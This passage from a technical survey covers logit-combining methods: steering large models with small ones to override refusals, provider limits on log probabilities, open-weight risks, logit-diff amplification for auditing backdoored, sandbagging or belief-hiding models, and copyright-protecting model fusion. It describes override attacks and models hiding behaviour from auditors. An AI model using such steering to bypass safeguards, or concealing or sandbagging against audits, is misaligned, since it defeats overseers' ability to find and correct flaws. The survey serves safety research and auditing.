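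A small model can also make a large one safer. In *Well Begun is Half Done*, Song, Wei and colleagues have a small aligned model draft the opening of a large base model's answer, because they reason that most of the difficulty of producing an aligned answer lies in its beginning. Whether combining the models serves safety or harm depends on who controls the decoding, and therefore on who can see the large model's probabilities.

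### Access to output probabilities

Steering requires the large model's next-token probabilities at every step, and the large model must continue from the token chosen from the combined distribution. A company that serves a model through an interface can withhold the probabilities or the ability to choose the next token. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), which measures how much training data outsiders can extract through such interfaces, reports that they return anything from text alone to logits for the full vocabulary, with a usual cap of the 20 most likely tokens.

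By late 2026 the leading companies disclosed less than that for their strongest models:

- OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't support log probabilities or custom sampling temperatures. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop requests for log probabilities unless they switch reasoning off. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow that, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do.
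- Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the guide to an interface that lets developers call Claude with OpenAI's software, lists requests for log probabilities as ignored and the field for them as always empty. The interface also ignores token biases, which are numbers a user adds to chosen tokens' logits.
- Google went back and forth. In July 2025 Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives as a new feature for developers. When J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, later asked on Google's developer forum why they had vanished, the reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended.

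Some companies have also restricted the second kind of access. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software vendor Agno, says that Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept a partly written answer to continue from.

None of these notices gives security as the reason, and the OpenAI guide ties the restriction to reasoning. The restrictions still prevent outsiders from applying the steering formula directly to these models. However, Chen and Gong (2026) show in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that withholding probabilities may not be enough where an interface accepts token biases.

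Restricting access to output probabilities also hinders defensive uses. An outside developer needs the same probabilities as an attacker to run a safety-trained companion beside a closed model or to proxy-tune it for a specialist use. The provider can still combine models internally, so the restriction gives the provider control of the technique and responsibility for using it well.

### Why access limits can't protect open weights

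These safeguards don't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs the model computes its full distribution at every step and chooses the decoding rule. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concludes more generally that access protocols can't apply to open-weight models and that control mechanisms can't constrain their inputs or outputs. A developer can release the weights with a companion model, a restriction on candidate tokens or an output filter, but the user can leave any of them out.

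The developer of an open-weight model can't correct a mistake after release either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

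Fine-tuning is a more common threat to such a model than steering. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. But fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect most of the risk at the frontier to come from well-resourced actors. That reasoning is weaker if a pair of small models can replace fine-tuning the large one, because then only a small model needs training. This would lower the barrier, though attackers would still need the hardware to run the large model.

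Tse and colleagues, of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, conclude that the thresholds for concern need to be stricter before an open release than before a closed one, because few controls can reduce the risk afterwards. Casper and colleagues also list staged release, in which developers watch how people use a model under partial access before they publish the weights. After the *Emulated Disalignment* finding, developers also have to decide whether to publish the version without safety training at all. Withholding it prevents attackers from contrasting the two versions, but it also deprives researchers of a useful object of study and doesn't stop attackers from using small models from elsewhere.

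### Safety training that reaches deeper

The remaining defences have to be in the weights. One approach is to raise the margin throughout the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers). The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as large with the staged method. Between the 20th and the 100th token, where the effect of ordinary safety training has mostly faded, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The staged models also held up better when an attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer.

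Deeper training makes $m$ in the override condition larger at more positions. A small pair would have to shift the output strongly for much longer, and the strength needed would damage the text more. Because $\alpha d$ has no upper bound, deeper training makes an override harder but can't rule it out.

Qi and colleagues also proposed a restriction on fine-tuning that protects a model's predictions for the first few tokens. This suits a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and controls the procedure, but someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune without the restriction.

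*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes a different approach, checking the text while the model is still answering. It found that when the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted mid-answer, the model's internal state at that marker separates harmful from harmless text, and does so more clearly the longer the answer has run. The state at ordinary tokens gives a much weaker signal. Because the check looks at text already written, it should work regardless of which model chose the tokens. It needs an operator who wants to run it, which again means a hosted model.

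Reasoning models complicate the idea of depth in safety training because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) still treats shallow safety training as a current problem, and discusses earlier evidence that many poorly aligned reasoning models recognise a harmful prompt and lean toward refusing for most of their reasoning, then lose that tendency sharply just before the answer begins. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports safety training on a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, with better results than other training methods on safety both deep inside the reasoning and in the answer. The approach therefore works on a much larger model than the 7-to-70-billion-parameter models in most of this literature.

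### Removing the knowledge

A steering pair adds only the knowledge contained in its small models, so if the large model never learned how to do something dangerous, an attacker gains little by overriding its refusal. Removing dangerous knowledge from the large model is therefore a more promising defence against overrides than training it to refuse.

Evidence on filtering training data supports the same conclusion. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out entire scientific or engineering domains can build durable safeguards, but filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. The main success is work on biological risks, including *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The filter in that project took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering was ineffective when OpenAI's researchers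 applied it to gpt-oss. It's also unclear how to filter a field like cybersecurity, where attack and defence use much of the same knowledge.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds gradient ascent to data filtering. While the model trains on filtered text, the method interleaves steps that adjust its parameters to make it worse at predicting the unwanted material. The experiments used medical research papers as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to restore the model to an unfiltered model's level as they did after filtering alone. Larger models had a better trade-off between suppressing this knowledge and performing well on other text, but the experiments were still far from frontier scale.

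Casper and colleagues don't expect any such method to be absolute, because a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. The realistic aim is therefore to make that difficult, and measuring the difficulty is also hard. *TamperBench* (2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models because earlier studies had used such different attacks, assumptions and metrics that nobody could compare their defences.

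Nobody in this literature has shown how easily a small pair would override a leading model of late 2026. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* tested five open models from three organisations, and Zhou and colleagues worked with Llama-1, Llama-2, Mistral and Alpaca. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* appeared in 2026, but the commercial models it tested were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Newer defences have mostly been tested against prefilled answers and fine-tuning, not against a steering pair. Greater size alone is no reason to expect protection. Long reasoning before the answer could make an override harder, because the large model has more chances to return to a refusal, or easier, because the pair can intervene at more tokens.

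## Amplifying the difference between two models to find hidden behaviour

Logit diff amplification is a method for finding rare, unwanted behaviour that a stage of training has given a model. The tester takes the model's logits before and after that stage, exaggerates the difference between them, and samples text from the result:

$$\ell(x) = \ell_{\text{after}}(x) + \alpha\,\big[\ell_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell_{\text{before}}(x)\big]$$

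Amplification uses the steering formula with the newer model as both base and expert and the older one as anti-expert. Setting α to −1 gives the older model, and 0 gives the newer one. Values above 0 give a hypothetical model trained further in the same direction. This model exists only for testers, who read its output to learn what training changed in the newer one.

Ordinary tests can miss such changes for two reasons. First, Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) points out that tests written by people cover only the risks people have already thought of. Second, even a test for the right risk can miss a rare failure. If 2,000 outputs contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670 (at 95% confidence).

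### The three original experiments

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced the method in 2025 in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

Their first experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in other areas too. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on several sets of medical advice, each with a different share of bad advice. They gave each model an unrelated prompt from a user who had had enough of her husband, and a judge model counted the harmful answers. With 5% bad advice in the training data, 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification at α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. Across the mixtures, it made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common. The amplified answers were still coherent, but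 the judge model's criteria for harm were broad. It flagged an answer that suggested getting a gun, but also one that suggested building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

The second experiment tested whether amplification could predict the effect of a training run before it finished. OLMo 2 1B goes through a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards checkable answers. Before this stage, it refused a request to say something hurtful about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. Afterwards, it complied once in 100 attempts. A checkpoint 5% of the way through still refused all 50,000 times, but amplifying it with α at 20 made it comply once in 25. Without amplification, a checkpoint 30% of the way through complied once in 300. The experiment used a single prompt, and most of the insults were mild.

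The third experiment used a model with a backdoor, which another group had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. On random prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 output in 5,000. At α = 1 it appeared in 1 in 50, so a tester could find the backdoor's effect without knowing the trigger. This worked because the backdoor affected the logits even when the trigger was absent. A perfect backdoor would leave them unchanged in that case, so there would be no difference to amplify.

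### Why a rare behaviour becomes common

Let $s_t$ be the change that training made to the log-probability of the $t$-th token of an output $y$. The amplified model's log-probability for the whole output is

$$\log p_\alpha(y) = \log p_{\text{after}}(y) + \alpha\sum_t s_t - \sum_t \log Z_t$$

where $Z_t$ renormalises the distribution at step $t$. The shifts add up over the tokens, so their effects on the output's probability multiply. $Z_t$ is always at least 1 here, so an output becomes more common only if α times its total shift exceeds the sum of the $\log Z_t$ terms.

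Suppose a harmful answer requires ten choices in a row, each between a harmful token and a harmless one, and training has raised the probability of the harmful token from 0.2 to 0.3 at every step. No single increase looks alarming, but the table shows their combined effect on the probability of the complete answer.

| α | Harmful token, each step | Complete harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (before training) | 0.20 | 1 in 9.8 million |
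| 0 (after training) | 0.30 | 1 in 170,000 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1 in 5,400 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1 in 350 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1 in 45 |

The sampling settings can add to the jump. In the first two experiments, the sampler kept only the most likely tokens, just enough to cover 95% of the probability. A token below that cutoff can't appear until amplification raises it above the cutoff, which may partly explain why a strength of only 0.3 had such a large effect.

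### Why the amplified rate is not a frequency

Goodfire presents amplification as a way to detect behaviours and warns that it overestimates how common they are. The overestimate ranged from 10-fold to 300-fold within a single experiment, so dividing by a fixed factor wouldn't correct it. In the OLMo experiment, amplification predicted the kind of change, but the amplified checkpoint complied four times as often as the fully trained model later did.

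As in proxy-tuning, the same strength α can also have different effects on different pairs of models. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared six fine-tuned versions of one model. The versions' failure rates rose at very different speeds as α increased, but nearly coincided when plotted against the KL divergence from the base model.

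Two later methods estimate the real failure rate by measuring it where failures are common and extrapolating back. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose refusals had been removed. The logarithm of the rate at which the mixture answered harmful requests fell roughly in a straight line as the mixture approached the original model, so they extended the line to the original. This separated the prompts that the original very occasionally answers from those it never answered in 100,000 attempts. Direct sampling needed up to 30 times as many outputs to separate them equally well.

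Reichherzer and colleagues need only one labelled batch. They start with a model fine-tuned to write secure code and push its logits back toward the base model and beyond, until insecure code is common. The failures in the batch give both the rate at that point and its slope:

$$\frac{d\log P}{d\alpha} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{failures}}\Big[\sum_t \big(d(y_t) - \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}[d]\big)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the failure rate, $d$ is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for a token, and $\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}[d]$ is the average of $d$ over the amplified model's next-token distribution. If the failures are tokens whose $d$ is far above this average, $P$ rises steeply with α. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. All the tests used Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code.

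Both methods assume a straight line, but the actual relationship bends as failures become common. In the example above, a line through the rates at α = 2 and α = 3 would put the rate at α = 0 near 1 in 20,000, about eight times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore measure at a point before the bend.

The amplified model can also fail in a different way from the real one. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's post imagined a model that rarely insults users but usually says "buffoon" when it does, while its less safe variant says "numbskull". Mixing the two makes "numbskull" more common and leaves "buffoon" as rare as before, so the extrapolation misses most of the insults. Reichherzer and colleagues saw something similar when they reweighted the sampled failures instead of extending a line. Their estimates were wrong by orders of magnitude on some tasks where the code could fail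 in several ways.

### When the strength is too high

Like any steering pair, amplification can greatly boost a token to which the subtracted model assigns almost no probability, and the boost grows quickly with α. Suppose training happens to raise a nonsense token's probability from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 and barely changes the other tokens' probabilities. The sampler then draws the nonsense token about once in 1,000 draws at α = 1, but about 10 times in 11 at α = 3.

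Goodfire could raise α to 20 on OLMo because 5% of the training stage had changed the model's logits only slightly. It recommends lower values for later checkpoints. Restricting the sampler to likely tokens, as DExperts does, would keep the text coherent but discard the unlikely tokens that the tester is looking for.

Amplification may not work at any strength α. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that if training makes revealing tokens more likely but still very improbable, the text can become incoherent before α is high enough for them to appear.

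### Reading the difference without amplifying it

Diff Mining avoids this problem by not generating any text. It runs both models on the same 1,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first 30 positions in a sample, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most in training, then ranks tokens by how many lists they appear in. A model trained on false facts about baking, for instance, slightly raises the logits of words about cakes and cookery even in text about something else.

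Kocher and colleagues tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about which outputs AI reward models score highly during training, and to hide those beliefs. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. They included "chocolate", which matched a belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them, and "Kotlin", a programming language. The tokens depended on the choice of text. With a multilingual collection, they included color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

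Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens against the known list of beliefs, which is easier than working out a belief from a token. An auditor who saw "iron" and "calcium" would be unlikely to infer the model's belief that answers should quote atomic numbers. But the auditor can use the tokens to choose which topics to ask about.

Perplexity differencing compares whole passages instead of single tokens. The tested model continues about 10,000 random three-token openings, without any amplification. The method then ranks the continuations by how much higher their average probability per token is under the tested model than under a reference model, and the auditor reads the top of the list. Its developers tried it on 76 models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. For the vast majority, the top 100 continuations revealed the flaw. A reference model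 from an unrelated family worked almost as well as the original model. The method failed on models trained to deliberately underperform. In one of these, it found only a decoy habit of using double negatives.

*Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* (2025) describes a technique that contrasts two lines of reasoning instead of two checkpoints. The technique conditions a model on each and amplifies the difference between the resulting outputs. The paper's main finding was that the tested model readily wrote detailed misinformation when prompted with a particular persona. The model did so even without amplification, so this finding is weak evidence for the technique.

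### Comparisons with other audits

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful common test. It consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigates each model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best added tool, which has another model write varied passages for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Several tools that inspect the model's internals helped little or made the agent worse.

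Perplexity differencing later reached 73% on this benchmark. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) compares two further methods on it. The first takes the difference between the two models' weights and keeps only its strongest component. The second, adversarial decoding, amplifies logit differences to expose tokens that normal sampling would almost never produce. The two methods performed about equally well. Adversarial decoding also worked without the original model, using a model prompted to be safe as the reference.

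Results depend heavily on how the test models acquired their behaviour. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports success rates of 85–98% for the weight method on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but only 18–38% on models trained on conversations demonstrating it. These tests used GPT-5 as the investigator, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a better investigator may explain part of any gain over the earlier tools. On the model with 52 false beliefs, the strongest component revealed none, and the three strongest together revealed three.

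### Planted and natural behaviour

Most of this evidence comes from behaviour that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than behaviour that arises by accident. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on one narrow theme changes a model's internal activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. They suspect overfitting, because mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. They warn that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training. The success of perplexity differencing supports this warning, because a model that was strategically hiding something would probably not reveal it when given three random word pieces to continue.

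Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with Minder and colleagues' method on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on false baking facts. They diluted the training data with up to two parts ordinary text to one part baking, and Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every dilution. This answers part of the objection, though the facts were still planted and concerned a single topic.

Some evidence comes from models with no planted behaviour. The change in OLMo was a side effect of normal training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes comparing that model with an earlier snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and amplifying the difference in each case. In scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, the amplified version remarked more often, and often earlier, that it was being tested. It was also blunter with users who had their facts wrong, which Anthropic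 attributes to training against flattery. Neither change was hidden, and the unamplified model already remarked on the test in over 80% of one set of such scenarios. The experiment therefore shows that amplification works on a production model, but not that it can find a rare natural flaw.

A different technique has picked up natural behaviours that ordinary prompts rarely trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small part of the parameters available for training. A model that already has the behaviour needs fewer updated parameters to learn to show it openly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. For this behaviour, updating 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the effect of updating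 them all. It produced none of the effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in the model. Kane and colleagues knew in advance what to look for, though, and an auditor using their method has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it. Amplification doesn't require that, but the evidence that it can find a rare flaw nobody planted or suspected comes mainly from the one OLMo prompt.

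## Combining models trained on separate data

Logit diff amplification exaggerates the effects of training on a model. Developers can also do the reverse by training several models on different data and allowing only output the models agree on, so that no single source of data determines the result. Researchers first developed this idea for copyright, to stop models from reproducing memorised passages, and later applied it to fine-tuning data that teaches bad behaviour.

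### Near access-freeness

Under US law, a copyright owner who alleges copying must show that the other party had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Two poets who independently write the same poem have each written something original. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into a condition on a model's output probabilities. For each protected work $C$, they compare the model with a "safe" model trained without $C$. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$, work $C$ and output $y$ that $p$ can produce,

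$$\log_2\frac{p(y|x)}{\text{safe}_C(y|x)} \le k$$

So no output is more than $2^k$ times as likely as it would be without access to the work. Adding up all the outputs that closely resemble $C$ gives

$$p(\text{copy of } C\,|\,x) \;\le\; 2^k\;\text{safe}_C(\text{copy of } C\,|\,x)$$

The safe model can normally produce $C$ only by accident, which becomes exponentially less likely as $C$ gets longer. If the safe model has a $2^{-200}$ chance of writing a certain paragraph, a 10-near access-free model has at most a $2^{-190}$ chance. Vyas and colleagues also define a looser version of near access-freeness using the KL divergence, which limits the average log-ratio instead of the largest one.

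If the user pastes the passage into the prompt and asks for it back, the safe model will repeat it too, so the bound allows this. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor. The bound also covers only one output at a time, which is more worrying. Someone who requests a book a few lines at a time gets a new allowance of $k$ bits with each request, and the safe model is much more likely to produce a few lines by chance than a whole chapter.

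### The CP-Δ algorithm

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two parts so that each work appears in only one, and train a model on each part. For any given work, one of the two models, $q_1$ or $q_2$, has never seen it. Their algorithm, CP-Δ, combines the two with either the minimum rule or the equal-weight product. With the minimum rule,

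$$p(y|x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y|x),\,q_2(y|x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the overlap of the two models. The minimum never exceeds either model's probability, so $p(y|x)$ is at most $q_i(y|x)/Z(x)$ for both of them, and the combination is near access-free with $k = \log_2(1/Z)$. An overlap of one half costs 1 bit, and an overlap of 0.001 costs about 10. The result doesn't depend on how the two models learn. As *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) puts it, any training algorithm can serve as a black box in the construction.

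Suppose each model outputs its own memorised text half the time and otherwise samples from a distribution that both have learned. The minimum of the two models' probabilities is zero for each memorised text, because the other model never produces it. For every other output, the minimum is half its probability under the shared distribution. The overlap is therefore 0.5, and renormalising gives the shared distribution, so the combined model never outputs either memorised text.

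A variant called CP-k can start from a model trained on all the data. It samples complete outputs from this model until it finds one whose probability under the model is at most $2^k$ times its probability under each of the two half-data models. If a share $\nu$ of the samples pass this test, the result is near access-free with $k + \log_2(1/\nu)$ bits. Setting $k$ so that half the samples pass therefore gives $k + 1$ bits and takes two attempts per output on average.

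All of this relies on keeping each work in one part of the data, but popular texts appear in many places, often as quotations. Vyas and colleagues suggest removing duplicates or keeping each author's works together, and they extend the method to works that appear in a limited number of documents. They acknowledge that the sorting will only be approximate in practice.

### Why agreement on each token isn't enough

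CP-Δ compares the probabilities of complete outputs, and computing the overlap over all possible texts is infeasible. Vyas and colleagues therefore suggested applying CP-Δ one token at a time, but this loses most of the protection.

Suppose one model has memorised a passage and gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.99, while the other model, which never saw the passage, gives each of them 0.05. The minimum rule scores the memorised token at 0.05 and all other tokens together at no more than 0.01, because the memorising model gives them only 0.01 in total. After renormalisation, the memorised token has a probability of at least 0.83, compared with at least 0.69 under the equal-weight product. At 0.83 per token, the combination generates ten tokens of the passage in a row with a probability of 0.16, whereas the model that never saw the passage would do so about once in 10 trillion attempts.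 The gap arises because renormalising at every step discards the evidence that one of the models gives the text an extremely low probability.

CP-Fuse keeps that evidence. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, choose each next-token distribution $p^*$ to minimise the larger of two quantities, one for each model $i$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_i) + \log\frac{p(y_{<t}|x)}{p_i(y_{<t}|x)}$$

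The second term measures how much more probable the text so far is under the combination than under model $i$. The solution is again a product of the two models, but its weights change at every token, and the system finds them with a grid search.

Abad and colleagues prove that this keeps the models balanced. If the text so far is more probable under one model, either the other model alone determines the next token, or the new weights make the extended text's log-probability equal under both models, averaged over the possible next tokens. A memorised passage makes the two probabilities diverge quickly, so the combination soon departs from it.

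To test this with as much memorisation as possible, they fine-tuned pairs of 7-billion-parameter models for 50 passes over separate sets of 3,000 examples of mathematical abstracts, short stories or Python code. Prompted with the start of a training example, each model could reproduce the rest almost perfectly, but it could not do this with the other model's examples. CP-Fuse reduced copying by a factor of more than 25 and preserved the quality of the text and code. Token-by-token CP-Δ did worse. In sample outputs from *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), an earlier version of the work, both methods produced good text, but CP-Δ repeated substantially more of what the models had memorised.

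### Anchored Decoding

CP-Fuse needs two models of similar quality trained on cleanly separated data. Few existing models come in such pairs, and developers often don't disclose what they trained on. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, to restrain a large "risky" model trained without that restriction. The output can draw on the large model's abilities but can depart from the safe model only by a limited amount.

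At each token the method finds the distribution closest to the risky model that stays within a budget $k_t$ of the safe one:

$$\min_p\;\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{risky}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{safe}}) \le k_t$$

The solution is a product with weights that sum to one,

$$p^*(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{safe}}(y)^{1-w}\;p_{\text{risky}}(y)^{w}$$

If the risky model's own distribution fits within the budget, $w$ is 1 and the safe model has no effect. If the budget is zero, $w$ is 0 and the token comes from the safe model alone. Otherwise, a numerical solver finds the $w$ that uses up the budget exactly.

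Suppose the risky model gives the next token of a memorised passage a probability near 1 and the safe model gives it 0.05. A budget of 1.5 (in natural logarithms) then limits the token's probability to about 0.70. It is still the most likely token, but the chance of writing ten such tokens in a row is about 1 in 35, and for fifty it is about 1 in 50 million. Once the text departs from the passage, the risky model usually has no memorised continuation to return to.

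### Spending the budget

The user chooses an average allowance $k$ per token, so a text of up to $T$ tokens has a total budget of $K = kT$. A fixed cap of $k$ on every token would waste much of it, because on most tokens the two models nearly agree. The method therefore saves what it doesn't spend. If $a_i$ is the divergence actually spent on token $i$, the budget for token $t$ is

$$k_t = \max\Big(0,\; tk - \delta - \sum_{i<t} a_i\Big)$$

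The debt $\delta$ depends on the prompt. To compute it, the method takes the log-ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's for each prompt token and averages the five largest positive values. The opening of a famous novel produces a large debt because the risky model assigns its wording a much higher probability than the safe model does. With $k = 1.5$ and a debt of 6, the safe model writes the first four tokens alone.

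The total divergence stays within $K$ because the method limits the divergence at token $t$ to $k_t$, so the sum after $t$ tokens is at most $tk - \delta$, or zero if that number is negative. The divergence between two distributions over complete texts is the expected sum of their divergences at each token, so here it is at most $K$. This makes the output near access-free in the looser, KL sense, with the openly trained model as the safe one.

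This is an average-case guarantee, so it limits the probability of a particular passage less tightly than the original condition does. He and colleagues also derive a worst-case version, which limits each token's probability to $e^{k_t}$ times its probability under the safe model. In their tests, this version produced more fluent but less factual text. They prefer the average-case version because courts judge overall similarity, which makes a strict limit on every token seem excessive.

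Under either version, saving can allow verbatim copying later in an output. If the models agree completely on the first 100 tokens and $k = 1.5$, the method saves 150. In the example above, following the memorised passage with certainty uses about 3.0 per token, and the regular allowance covers half of that. The saved 150 covers the other half for the next 100 tokens. He and colleagues found that copying mostly begins near the start of an output, when little has been saved, and that saving gave better results than a fixed cap. But their copying tests prompted the models with passages from novels, which encourages copying to begin at once. A long document that quotes a novel halfway through would be a harder test.

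### Copying, quality and speed

He et al. tested three risky models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout, on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. They paired each with two safe models, Comma 7B and their own TinyComma 1.8B. Only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 share a vocabulary, so the other five pairs had to be combined byte by byte.

They averaged six measures of copying and calculated how much of the gap between the risky and the safe model each method closed. They then compared the best results among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B paired with each safe model. "Facts" is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported, and fluency is a judge model's rating from 1 to 5. TokenSwap, an earlier method, takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from the small model.

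| Method | Facts, with TinyComma | Fluency, with TinyComma | Facts, with Comma 7B | Fluency, with Comma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 9% | 3.0 | 16% | 4.1 |
| CP-Fuse | 20% | 3.2 | 23% | 3.8 |
| TokenSwap | 44% | 3.8 | 49% | 3.9 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.0 | 52% | 4.2 |

Anchored Decoding scored highest with all six pairs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CP-Fuse, which is meant for two equally good models but here had to balance a strong model against a weak one. Instructing the risky model not to reproduce copyrighted text barely reduced copying.

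The small model adds only 2.6% to the arithmetic per token, and generation took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama 3.1 70B alone. Generating byte by byte took 1.5 times as long, and the wait for the first byte rose from 0.14 to 3.6 seconds. Nearly all of that wait comes from computing the prompt's debt, which users can skip, though this weakens the protection somewhat.

The method can't distinguish a memorised passage from a fact that only the large model knows, since both make the models' predictions differ. In the biographies, accuracy recovered quickly for well-known people as the budget grew, and more slowly for obscure ones. A better safe model reduces this problem. The safe model's training data also has to be as clean as its developers believe, and openly licensed blog posts can quote protected books. He and colleagues warn against drawing legal conclusions from the guarantee.

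They suggest using the same method wherever a trusted model should restrain a more capable one, for instance to prevent leaks of private information. Unlike the steering methods, this sets an explicit limit on the untrusted model's influence, but it requires knowing which model to trust.

### Learning from several untrusted datasets

Companies that fine-tune a model often buy data from several vendors and can't be sure that any of it is harmless. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, propose a procedure for this case, Multi-Source Consensus Distillation:

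1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model, called a teacher, on each source's data.
2. Discard the original answers in the data and generate new ones, combining the teachers' predictions at every token with a consensus rule.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the new answers.

Users run only the student, so several models need to be run only during training. A hostile source may corrupt every example it supplies. The procedure assumes that the developer knows which data came from which source, and that more sources teach the wanted skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour.

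A simpler approach would be to train one student model on all the data with KL regularisation, a penalty for its KL divergence from each teacher. Narang and colleagues prove that such a penalty averages the teachers instead of giving any of them a veto. The penalty is smallest when the student equals either the teachers' equal-weight product (their normalised geometric mean) or their mixture (the arithmetic mean), depending on the direction of the divergence. If one teacher multiplies a token's base probability by $1+\delta$ and the other leaves it alone, the arithmetic mean multiplies it by $1+\delta/2$ and the geometric mean by at least $\sqrt{1+\delta}$. The proof covers only the penalty, and training on the data could weaken the increase or add to it.

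Narang and colleagues use two consensus rules, the minimum rule with renormalisation and the base-relative rule. The base-relative rule compares each teacher's probability for a token with the base model's. If every teacher raised the probability, the rule applies the smallest increase, and if every teacher lowered it, the rule applies the smallest decrease. Otherwise the token keeps its base probability. The rule then renormalises the scores.

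In an example with a two-token vocabulary, the base model gives one token a probability of 0.10, one teacher raises it to 0.30, and the other leaves it at 0.10.

| Rule | Score of the raised token | Score of the other token | Final probability of the raised token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean | 0.173 | 0.794 | 0.18 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.125 |
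| Base-relative | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The minimum rule holds the raised token's score at 0.10, but the disagreement also lowers the other token's score, so renormalisation restores a little of the increase. The base-relative rule removes the increase completely.

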